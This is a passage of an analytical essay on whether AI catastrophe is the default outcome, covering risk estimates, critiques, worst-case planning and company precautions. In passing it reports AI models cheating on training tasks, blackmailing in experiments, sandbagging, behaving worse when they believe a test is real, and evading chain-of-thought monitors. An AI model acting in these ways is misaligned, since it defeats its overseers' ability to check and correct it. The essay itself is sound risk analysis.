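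The argument leaves out which outcomes training favours, and image recognition shows why that matters. For any collection of labelled cat photos, astronomically many rules would label those photos correctly and nearly all other photos wrongly. Programs trained on such collections still recognise most new cats, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

Suppose 1,000 possible aims fit a system's training equally well, and 990 of them would be disastrous. If training is equally likely to produce each one, the chance of disaster is 99%. But if each of the ten good aims is 200 times as likely as each bad one, the good aims have a total weight of 2,000 against 990 for the bad ones, and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. The existence of bad aims therefore supports the precaution claim, but the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome depends on how often training produces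 them.

There is reason to expect training to favour good aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn ideas such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, so later training can build on them. Evolution could not turn genetic fitness into a motive in this way, because early humans had no concept of it.

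But training can favour bad aims by rewarding agreeable falsehoods or successful cheating, as happened at OpenAI. The bad aims it favours would be common in trained systems even if they were a small minority of all possible aims. We therefore learn very little about which aims an AI is likely to have by counting the possible ones.

### Two ways to calculate the risk

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

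| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
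| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the overall risk:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the total would have risen only to 9.9%, so he must also have assigned a higher probability to at least one of the later ones.

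The 9.9% is also the better figure to compare with the default claim, which assumes that somebody builds advanced AI, but it is still far below one half. To accept the default claim in this form, a person would have to be about 84% sure, on average, of each of the last four premises, two of which Carlsmith gave 40% each.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. Science might hit a barrier, or humanity might ban dangerous research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might not lead it to destroy people (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail. If each fails with the same probability x, given that the earlier ones have failed, destruction is more likely than not when:

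x⁴ > 0.5, so x > 0.84

Cappelen and colleagues show how the total varies for five imaginary people. The last row of this table leaves out the first two protections, to give the risk once powerful AI exists.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barrier works | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban works | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
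| Alignment works | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight works | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| AI destroys humanity | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |
| The same, once powerful AI exists | 1% | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |

The ban fan thinks humanity will probably survive, but mainly because advanced AI will never be built, and so still accepts the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. If it is built, only alignment and oversight could prevent humanity's destruction, and each would have to fail with a probability of about 71% for destruction to be more likely than not.

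Cappelen and colleagues do not endorse any one column, but they think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Their definition of destruction excludes a future in which AI rules politically but leaves people free in their private lives. Such a future would also be a permanent loss of control, so the full risk of catastrophe is somewhat higher than the risk of destruction.

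They also look ahead several thousand years, which makes oversight seem much less reliable. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years and a 63% chance within 1,000 years. They expect periods of extra danger whenever AI gains an ability that existing safeguards cannot handle. A long period without failures might not help, since developers would probably respond by building something more powerful.

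Their case against alignment is weaker. They argue that AI will compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not lead to destruction. Countries pursue conflicting interests for decades and favour their own citizens, but that alone does not show that they will destroy humanity.

Svarc also thinks instrumental convergence is too weak to fill the gap. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that does not mean he should always seek more. To predict destruction, one has to show that seizing power, even if it destroyed humanity, would be the best way to achieve many different aims. Bostrom's first idea would help here, because a system that could take over at almost no risk would need only a slight reason to do it. The default claim therefore depends heavily on how large a lead the AI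 would have.

### How the method can bias the answer

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an event look much less likely than it is. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about even odds at each stage, which put his overall chance at roughly 2%, but Trump won. Surviving the early stages was evidence that Trump would survive the later ones, so the later odds should have been higher. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares has argued that Carlsmith's method is biased in the same way.

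Carlsmith tried to avoid the mistake by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. But people struggle to fully imagine a world in which something they doubt has happened, and they tend to avoid numbers as high as 95%. Merging some steps is a simple check. Carlsmith gives his fourth and fifth premises a combined probability of 26%. If someone accepts that figure but would say 60% when asked directly about a permanent loss of power, their beliefs are contradictory. Using 60% instead would raise his overall estimate from 5% to 12%.

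Different protections may also fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both fail 25% of the time. But a system that has learned to deceive its trainers is harder to monitor. If oversight fails in 90% of the cases where alignment has failed, both fail 45% of the time. Amodei raises a similar problem with using some AI systems to restrain others, since companies train their systems in similar ways and the systems may go wrong together.

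Listing many routes to disaster raises the estimated chance of disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of about 40%, and it is easy to think of ten. But many routes will overlap, and a safeguard against one may block several others, so the combined chance may be lower. Dividing safety into steps also raises the estimate. If oversight works only when people detect a dangerous system, believe the warning, agree to act and act in time, an 80% chance at each step gives only a 41% chance of success.

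An incomplete list can also bias the answer in either direction. Carlsmith considers only AI that seeks power, so his total leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ways to survive, and adding a fifth protection that worked 30% of the time would cut every figure in their table by almost a third. If someone gets 5% by one method and 60% by another, the gap mainly shows that the choice of method affects the answer.

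### Amodei's weaker claim

Amodei accuses the pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. The argument is that developers train AI on many different tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the AI learns to seek power everywhere. Amodei thinks people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong.

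His main objection is that the argument assumes AI will pursue a single, narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. That training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

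This messiness worries Amodei too. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help researchers understand the environments. Hardly anyone would have predicted either result from a general argument about incentives.

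Amodei therefore makes a weaker claim than the pessimists do. AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these will be persistent and coherent, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually on one that threatens humanity. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to eliminate the other players. We can see that the danger is real without knowing which of these will happen. This is a good argument for precaution, but Amodei rejects the idea that things will go wrong "by default".

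Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* collects several replies to Amodei. In one, Yudkowsky says the argument never depended on a single goal. He says writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that an AI with a hundred different goals would be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky is right that adding goals does not remove the reason to seek power, but Amodei's objection also concerns how a system pursues its goals. A system with a hundred goals might be safe if it also had a strong aversion to seizing power.

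Mowshowitz answers that the messiness is a way of coping with limited ability, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would drop it and act more or less optimally. People who become very good at something lose many bad habits, but they usually become better at pursuing the goals they already had, including goals about how to behave. It is therefore unclear why an AI would lose its aversion to seizing power.

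Harlan Stewart, whom thezvi also quotes, complains that Amodei reverses the burden of proof by demanding certainty of disaster before anyone changes course. That is a fair reply to someone who would build superintelligence until critics proved it deadly, but it does not make catastrophe more probable. Amodei's criticism is also limited, because an argument can fall well short of proof and still make its conclusion more likely than not. He gives no probability of his own, only reasons to doubt that anyone can derive a high one from general principles.

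### Whether anyone can test the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run the AI company Mechanize, whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They say a theory about how training works should make predictions about today's systems, even though they don't expect its proponents to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only explains results afterwards. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

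Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples in their online material, including blackmail in experiments, cheating on programming tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if AI had alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the examples fit human motives better. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, because evolution can change a brain only through a small set of genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly, much as upbringing shapes a child's values.

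S.K., a commenter on the forum LessWrong, answered the essay point by point, arguing that some AI behaviour does look alien, such as GPT-4o's and some Claude models' fascination with spirals. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but few people would respond to that by playing a robot Hitler. Human motives would not be very reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so the absence of takeover attempts shows little.

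The last reply is consistent with Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a dangerous system and a safe one would both behave well while they were weak, we cannot tell them apart by their good behaviour. Optimists who are confident that AI will remain safe once it can take over have the same problem. They may expect exactly the same behaviour until then as pessimists do, so neither side can claim that the evidence so far has confirmed its view.

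Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid a single decisive test. They expect AI to spend time in a middle range of power where people can find problems and fix them, much as Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. Developers made language models much more obedient this way. But the approach works only if systems in the middle range reveal the problems that stronger systems will have, and if people respond in time. Both conditions are also predictions, and the July 2026 incident is mixed evidence for them. People stopped the attack and studied it, but OpenAI had let the test continue despite an earlier warning sign.

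The objection that the case can't be tested is therefore strongest against the claim that a superintelligence would win and people would get no second chance. The claim about AI's aims is much easier to test, because researchers can study how training affects existing models.

### Whether safe AI needs exactly the right motives

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on more points than the other critics do. He finds it plausible that current methods give AIs strange motives, and accepts that an AI reshaping the whole future according to slightly wrong values might create a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, namely AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power.

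He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a standard that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI has a strange motive, but it is dangerous only if the two standards differ in a situation where it could seize power and the difference leads it to do so. Similarly, a program can recognise cats reliably even though its standard for a cat differs from a person's. The difference would matter much more if someone asked the program for the most catlike image possible, because it would then search for extreme cases where the standards differ.

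Carlsmith thinks this leaves a gap in the book's argument. Strange motives will produce strange behaviour in some situations, but Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that those motives will lead an AI to grab power in the situations it actually meets.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase a system's abilities only while it had no opportunity to take over, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep checking a random sample of that work. If the system could not tell which tasks they would check, its real work would differ less from its training.

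Following instructions safely is still hard. People will want AI to pursue long projects, such as making money over ten years, and more power would nearly always help. If developers teach the system not to lie, it may find a way to gain power without technically lying, and the same could happen with any list of forbidden acts. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each rule, since the system will break a rule with too little weight when the stakes are high, and may become too cautious to be useful if the weight is too great.

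Carlsmith's reply works best for AI of intermediate ability, which would have few safe chances to rebel and could help researchers make its successors safer. He calls relying on a superintelligence with strange motives extremely dangerous, and hopes researchers will find a better method before anyone has to do so. His essay, written when he was about to join Anthropic, gives a good reason to doubt that strange motives alone make catastrophe probable, but the reason is weaker for anyone who expects companies to rush through the intermediate stage.

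### Observations that should change the estimate

An observation supports the default claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks a current model would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time if the claim is true and 99% of the time if it is false. A pass should lower their estimate only to about 48%, but a failure should raise it to about 91%.

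Carlsmith complains that worried people count every case of bad AI behaviour as evidence and ignore the good cases. This example shows that a bad case can reasonably count for more, but the good cases still add up. Ten passes on unrelated tests would lower the estimate from 50% to 28%, though ten on nearly identical tests would lower it much less.

Systems that pursued strange, long-term aims of their own at the expense of the tasks people gave them would be strong evidence for the default claim. Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of this. The models he discusses misbehaved mostly to finish a task, to be helpful, or for some other easily understood reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern because they were trying to pass a test.

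The claim would also be more credible if misbehaviour became more strategic as models improved. The evidence on this is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues found no such trend, while OpenAI saw cheating increase during some of its training runs.

Signs that models behave well only when observed would weaken the case for relying on oversight, and researchers have found some. When Anthropic altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would treat a test as real, the model behaved worse. This makes passing a safety test less reassuring, although researchers can use the same technique to uncover the problem.

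If a fix for a model's bad behavior kept working in new situations and in much stronger models, that would be evidence against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Anthropic's success in stopping blackmail by its models is only a modest example of such a fix.

Faster progress in AI raises the overall risk of catastrophe because it makes a scientific barrier to advanced AI less likely. But the default claim already assumes that somebody builds advanced AI, so faster progress should raise belief in that claim only if it leaves less time to make the systems safe. Similarly, an effective treaty would lower the overall risk, but it wouldn't be evidence that superintelligence would be any safer if somebody built it.

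The most useful experiment would test the gap between before and after on a smaller scale. Developers could choose their safety methods using weaker models, apply them unchanged to a much stronger one, and count how often the methods worked the first time. Repeated success would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, especially if the stronger model had new opportunities to misbehave and had not detected that it was being tested. Both sides would have to commit to a prediction beforehand. Barnett and colleagues criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for failing to make clear predictions, but their own essay contains none precise enough for such an experiment to refute.

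## Planning for the worst case without believing it will happen

Someone who rejects the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome may still have good reason to plan as if it were true. Hospitals keep backup generators for power cuts their managers do not expect, and nobody takes this as a prediction. With AI, it is harder to separate what people believe from what they prepare for, because many safety researchers spend their careers on disasters they consider unlikely.

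A worst-case assumption is an assumption that things are bad, which people adopt for planning or design whether or not they believe it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that he and his colleagues made such assumptions for several reasons and often confused them. His *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) describes six of them. Mary Phuong, whom he thanks for her suggestions, proposed splitting the subject into two questions. One is when people should believe that things will go badly, because they really will. The other is when people should work on cases where things go badly, however likely those cases are.

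### Reasons to expect the worst

The presence of an adversary is one reason to expect the worst. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, and only one plan in a million is both disastrous and able to get past them. A system that picked plans at random would almost never pick such a plan. But a misaligned system might be looking for one, and if it is good at searching, the plan's rarity offers little protection. Similarly, if there are ten equally common ways past a safeguard and engineers block nine, they prevent 90% of accidental failures but may not slow down a capable adversary. Shlegeris thinks people facing an adversary are right to assume the worst and to look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

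Things can also go badly without an adversary if most of the systems that training could produce are misaligned, as in the argument from counting possible aims. But an adversary who could choose the system would choose a dangerous one every time, while a training process with an even chance of producing a safe system would give people an even chance of surviving.

Shlegeris admits that he confused these two arguments until just before he wrote the essay, which is an easy mistake to make. A researcher can show that training could produce a dangerous system that can pass every test without showing that training will produce one.

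Ryan Greenblatt, whom Shlegeris also thanks, suggested a more general reason: people's plans usually go worse than they expect. A recent example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well AI can hack. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two had done so by December. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, adds that hacking ability grew faster than the institute forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year. This record is a good reason to add a margin to forecasts of AI's hacking ability, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe will follow.

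### Reasons to work on bad cases anyway

The researchers who invented public-key cryptography wanted people to be able to communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. Shlegeris imagines a cryptographer conceding that this assumption is unrealistically pessimistic, since usually nobody is listening, but explaining that it is useful anyway. If a method works against an eavesdropper who reads everything, it will also work against one who reads less. If no method works, the cryptographer learns that people must keep eavesdroppers off the line instead.

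AI researchers use assumptions in the same way. Some design methods for finding a model's dangerous behaviour on the assumption that nobody can read anything useful from the model's internal workings. They do not necessarily believe this, but they want a method that will still work if attempts to read those workings fail.

OpenAI tested its monitoring in a similar way, by telling its model GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could evade detection when deliberately doing badly on tests, and sometimes when carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions when nobody tells it to. The monitoring test is still useful because a later model might try to evade the monitors without being told to.

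However, a pessimistic assumption can make a problem impossible to solve. If researchers assume that a model is much cleverer than they are, hides its aims perfectly and can defeat every tool they have, no method will pass. The best option in the worst case may also be a poor one in ordinary cases. For example, the safest response to an AI that deceives people at every opportunity is not to use it, but that would be wasteful if the AI were honest.

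Another reason to work on unlikely cases is that there may be many of them. Shlegeris does not think a terrorist is likely to join the workers who label an AI's training data and then poison the data, but he guesses there are about 100 other scenarios as plausible as that one. If each had a 0.5% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. Someone could therefore reasonably work to prevent each one while expecting that it won't happen.

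People may also choose a bad case because their work would make the most difference there. When somebody objects that a case is far-fetched, Shlegeris recommends a different answer depending on why the person chose it. He gives no answer for Greenblatt's point about overoptimism, but the natural one is to point to past forecasts.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Does the speaker expect it? | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
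|---|---|---|
| An adversary is looking for it | Yes | It would be a strange thing to happen by chance, but something is searching for it. Show that there is no adversary, or nothing for it to find. |
| Most possible outcomes are bad | Yes | I disagree. Let's argue about how common the bad outcomes are. |
| People are usually too optimistic | Somewhat | Forecasts like yours have been too hopeful before. |
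| A solution would cover milder cases | Not necessarily | I agree, but a solution here would probably work whatever happens. |
| Work counts for most there | Not necessarily | I agree, but this is where I can make the biggest difference. |
| Many small things could go wrong | Not this one in particular | I agree, but it is still worth preventing. |

A researcher might study deceptive AI because a solution would also cover honest AI. If she responds to a sceptic by insisting that deception is likely, she has to defend a forecast that her work doesn't depend on. Conversely, someone who did predict a disaster can claim, when challenged, that it was only a planning assumption. A listener can usually tell which is meant by asking whether the speaker thinks the worst case will happen.

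### Where a little more work counts most

Shlegeris suggests thinking of success as depending on the gap between how much progress people make on safety and how hard the problem turns out to be. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, it is:

1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The curve relating progress to the chance of catastrophe, p, is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. A small amount of extra progress reduces p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p).

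| Chance of catastrophe | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

A little work therefore lowers the risk about 25 times as much when the risk is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. A tenth of a unit of progress would lower a 50% risk by about 2.5 percentage points, but a 1% or 99% risk by only about 0.1 points.

Now suppose an optimist thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. Her overall P(doom) is about 6%. She can do a little work that helps only if the problem is easy, or the same amount that helps only if it is hard. The values of the two are:

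Easy: 0.9 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.009

Hard: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

She should prepare for the hard case, even though she thinks the easy one is nine times as likely. Preparing remains the better choice until the chance of the hard case falls below about 4%.

By the same calculation, a pessimist who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 99% and a 10% chance that it is 50% should prepare for the world where it is 50%. In general, people should prepare for worse worlds than they expect if they think catastrophe is unlikely, and for better ones if they think it is likely. In an essay on the same curve, Yudkowsky imagines a security expert who won't help a careless project make small improvements, because the project is so unlikely to succeed that the improvements would hardly matter.

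By this argument, a person who wants to work where it counts most should plan for a moderately bad case, not the worst she can imagine. If the optimist's hard case carried a 99% risk rather than 50%, a little work on it would be worth only 0.1 × 0.0099, or about 0.001, and she should work on the easy case. The cryptographer may still have good reason to choose an extreme assumption.

A person's overall P(doom) also doesn't show how much their work can achieve. Someone might put it at 50% because they think the problem is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. A little more work would then barely change the risk in either case.

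Nobody has measured the curve, so these figures only illustrate the argument. They also leave out what other people are doing. If most researchers are already working on the 50% cases, the best projects may be taken, and a neglected case could be a better choice. The formula applies only to small steps. Going from a 99% risk to a 50% risk takes as much progress on this curve as going from 50% to 1%, and a treaty that achieved either would be extremely valuable.

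Shlegeris observes that many prominent alignment researchers put P(doom) well below 50% and study surprisingly bad scenarios for roughly this reason. So the time a researcher spends studying a disaster is poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

### Companies that acted before they had proof

AI companies have also prepared for dangers they had not confirmed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having determined that the model needed them. A model needs them if it can give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

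Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the ASL-3 protections, and settling the question takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It also wanted to have the protections ready before they became necessary, and to start finding and fixing their faults. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the even stricter ASL-4 protections, so it was not assuming the worst about everything.

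OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI gives that rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that it had no "definitive evidence" that this system could.

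The test results were mixed. On ten difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments. Experts thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that the system's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) nevertheless thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without strong safeguards.

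OpenAI's main reason was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one could seem only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI therefore treated the threshold as crossed before any single release had clearly crossed it, which partly addresses Vredenburgh's worry about 50 releases that each look acceptable.

Both companies were weighing the risk of adding unnecessary safeguards, which use computing power and block some harmless requests, against the risk of leaving out necessary ones, which might let a model help somebody make a weapon. That is a good reason to act early, but somebody still has to find out whether the danger is real. OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, did not settle the question, because OpenAI used nearly the same wording when it gave that model a High rating.

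On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the company's highest rating. A model earns that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes precautions that the company took before it knew whether Astra had reached that level, including pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

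By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It wrote a new test using 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra then broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system in tests run by experts, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

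The UK institute's Zero Energy test supports this rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a way in and gave the models only the goal of recovering the password data of an administrator's account. This closely matches the second way of earning a Critical rating.

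But the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and a bigger budget or human help might improve their results. So the test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of how often attacks will succeed or whether a catastrophe is likely.

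### Caution added at every step

Cautious assumptions can badly distort an estimate when people multiply them. Suppose a plan for keeping AI under control works only if five things go right. An analyst honestly thinks that each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone right. The plan's chance of working is then:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

To be on the safe side, the analyst lowers each figure to 50%:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

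None of the five changes looks extreme, but together they cut the plan's chance of success to about a tenth of the honest estimate. The chance of failure rises from 67% to 97%. If the analyst publishes the 97% without explaining where it came from, readers will take it for a forecast, and a government might abandon a plan that had a one-in-three chance of working.

The same habit can make a danger look too small. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance. A scientist who dislikes making strong claims might enter 50% for each and report a risk of 3% instead of 33%. The analyst and the scientist would both call themselves cautious, but the analyst is worried about overlooking a danger and the scientist about exaggerating one.

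This can happen without anyone intending it. If five specialists estimate one step each, and each adds a safety margin without saying so, the person who multiplies their figures may not know the margins are there. It is better for the specialists to give their best estimates and for the person combining them to add one margin at the end. A regulator could then see that the plan has a 33% chance of working, decide to count on only 20%, and explain how much of the difference is caution.

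### Planning assumptions quoted as findings

People can also mistake a planning assumption for a finding. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. The article's summary was accurate, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought OpenAI had already confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI did confirm this a few weeks later, but further tests could equally have shown that Astra fell short, and many readers would never have seen the correction.

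A far more serious case began in November 2001, when advisers told the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, that Osama bin Laden had met a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission shortly before the September 11 attacks. They discussed how likely it was that the scientist had offered to help al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of such help, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". This became known as the one percent doctrine.

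Cheney was talking about how to respond, not about what was true. But a government that responds to a possibility as if it were certain loses much of its reason to find out whether it is true. It will also accept far too much harm to prevent it. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people, has a 1% chance of happening, and can be prevented by military action. Preventing it would save 1,000 lives in expectation. An official who treated the attack as certain would count 100,000 lives saved, and might approve the action even if it would kill 50,000 people.

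The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised Cheney's doctrine in the London Review of Books in April 2008, while reviewing Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Some people would allow torture if it were certain that a prisoner knew where a nuclear bomb was about to go off. Waldron points out that under Cheney's doctrine, a small chance that the bomb exists and the prisoner knows about it would be enough to justify it.

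Waldron's other main example is the Iraq war. He thinks some American officials lied when they said they were convinced that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Others sincerely thought it possible, and might have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Either figure was far higher than the doctrine required, but the weapons did not exist.

The doctrine also gives officials no way to set priorities, because it treats both a 1% threat and a 60% threat as certain. Waldron describes how American authorities came to suspect that al-Qaida was hiding target locations in digital images. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, but the suspicion turned out to have little or no basis.

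Sunstein treats the doctrine as one version of the precautionary principle and objects to it for much the same reason, that it takes too little account of the "substitute risks" a response can create. Waldron applies this objection to Iraq, where a war meant to prevent a possible catastrophe led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths. But he also faults Sunstein for giving too little attention to who bears the burdens. Sunstein prefers to value a danger by what people would pay to avoid it, which can give poor people's lives less weight because they can pay less.

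Cheney's government did not apply the rule consistently either. The philosopher Bertram (2008) notes in *The one per cent doctrine* that it did not treat climate change as a certainty, although even determined sceptics must have put the chance of man-made warming above 1%. Officials could just as easily apply the rule selectively to AI. One could treat a 1% chance that a new model will escape human control as a certainty and demand a halt, while another could do the same with a 1% chance that a rival country will build a dangerous model first and demand a race.

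## Recognising when precaution has turned into fatalism

Treating a small risk as a certainty can lead people to do far too much about it, as Cheney's one percent doctrine did. It can also lead them to do nothing, through a series of inferences that each sound natural:

1. The risk is serious.
2. So we should treat it as certain.
3. So it is certain.
4. So nothing will stop it.
5. So precautions are pointless.

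Suppose an engineer tells a town council that the dam above the town has a 5% chance of failing this winter, and that a repair would cut the chance to 1%. The council is right to call the risk serious, but it then decides to treat failure as certain. That makes sense for the evacuation plan, which has to work if the dam breaks, but not for deciding whether to abandon the town, which might be worth doing only if the chance of failure were much higher than 5%.

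After months of drills, people in the town start saying "when the dam goes" instead of "if", though nothing about the dam has changed. They have turned a rule for planning into a belief about the world, like someone who is taught to handle every gun as if it were loaded and concludes that every gun is loaded.

This mistake can be comforting. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay by a new parent who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, describes a temptation to raise one's P(doom) because a certain disaster can be easier to bear than an uncertain one. Bad news also hurts less when someone has already given up hope. The essay adds that depression seems to make every prediction gloomier, so a rising estimate may reflect a person's mood more than anything they have learned.

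The claim that catastrophe is the default outcome describes what will happen without special countermeasures, much as one might say that a dam is certain to fail unless somebody repairs it. A fatalist leaves out that condition and concludes that nothing will stop the failure. This can mean either that nobody will bother to repair the dam or that no repair would work. Someone who believes only the first can still try to get the dam repaired.

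The last inference fails even if the dam is beyond repair, because moving people out of the valley would still save them. Similarly, a treaty that only postponed extinction by ten years would give 8 billion people ten more years of life. But the council has started from the engineer's reason for repairing the dam and talked itself into cancelling the repair.

### The idle argument

The inference from "it will happen" to "precautions are pointless" is ancient. In one version, if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is useless. The Greeks named this the idle argument because anyone it persuaded might give up doing anything. Philosophers were still discussing it when *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* appeared in 1995.

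Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate himself, but he replied that some events are fated together. If a coat is fated to survive, its owner is also fated to look after it, and it survives because of that care. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The argument that the outcome will be the same "whether or not" the patient calls one wrongly assumes that the doctor makes no difference.

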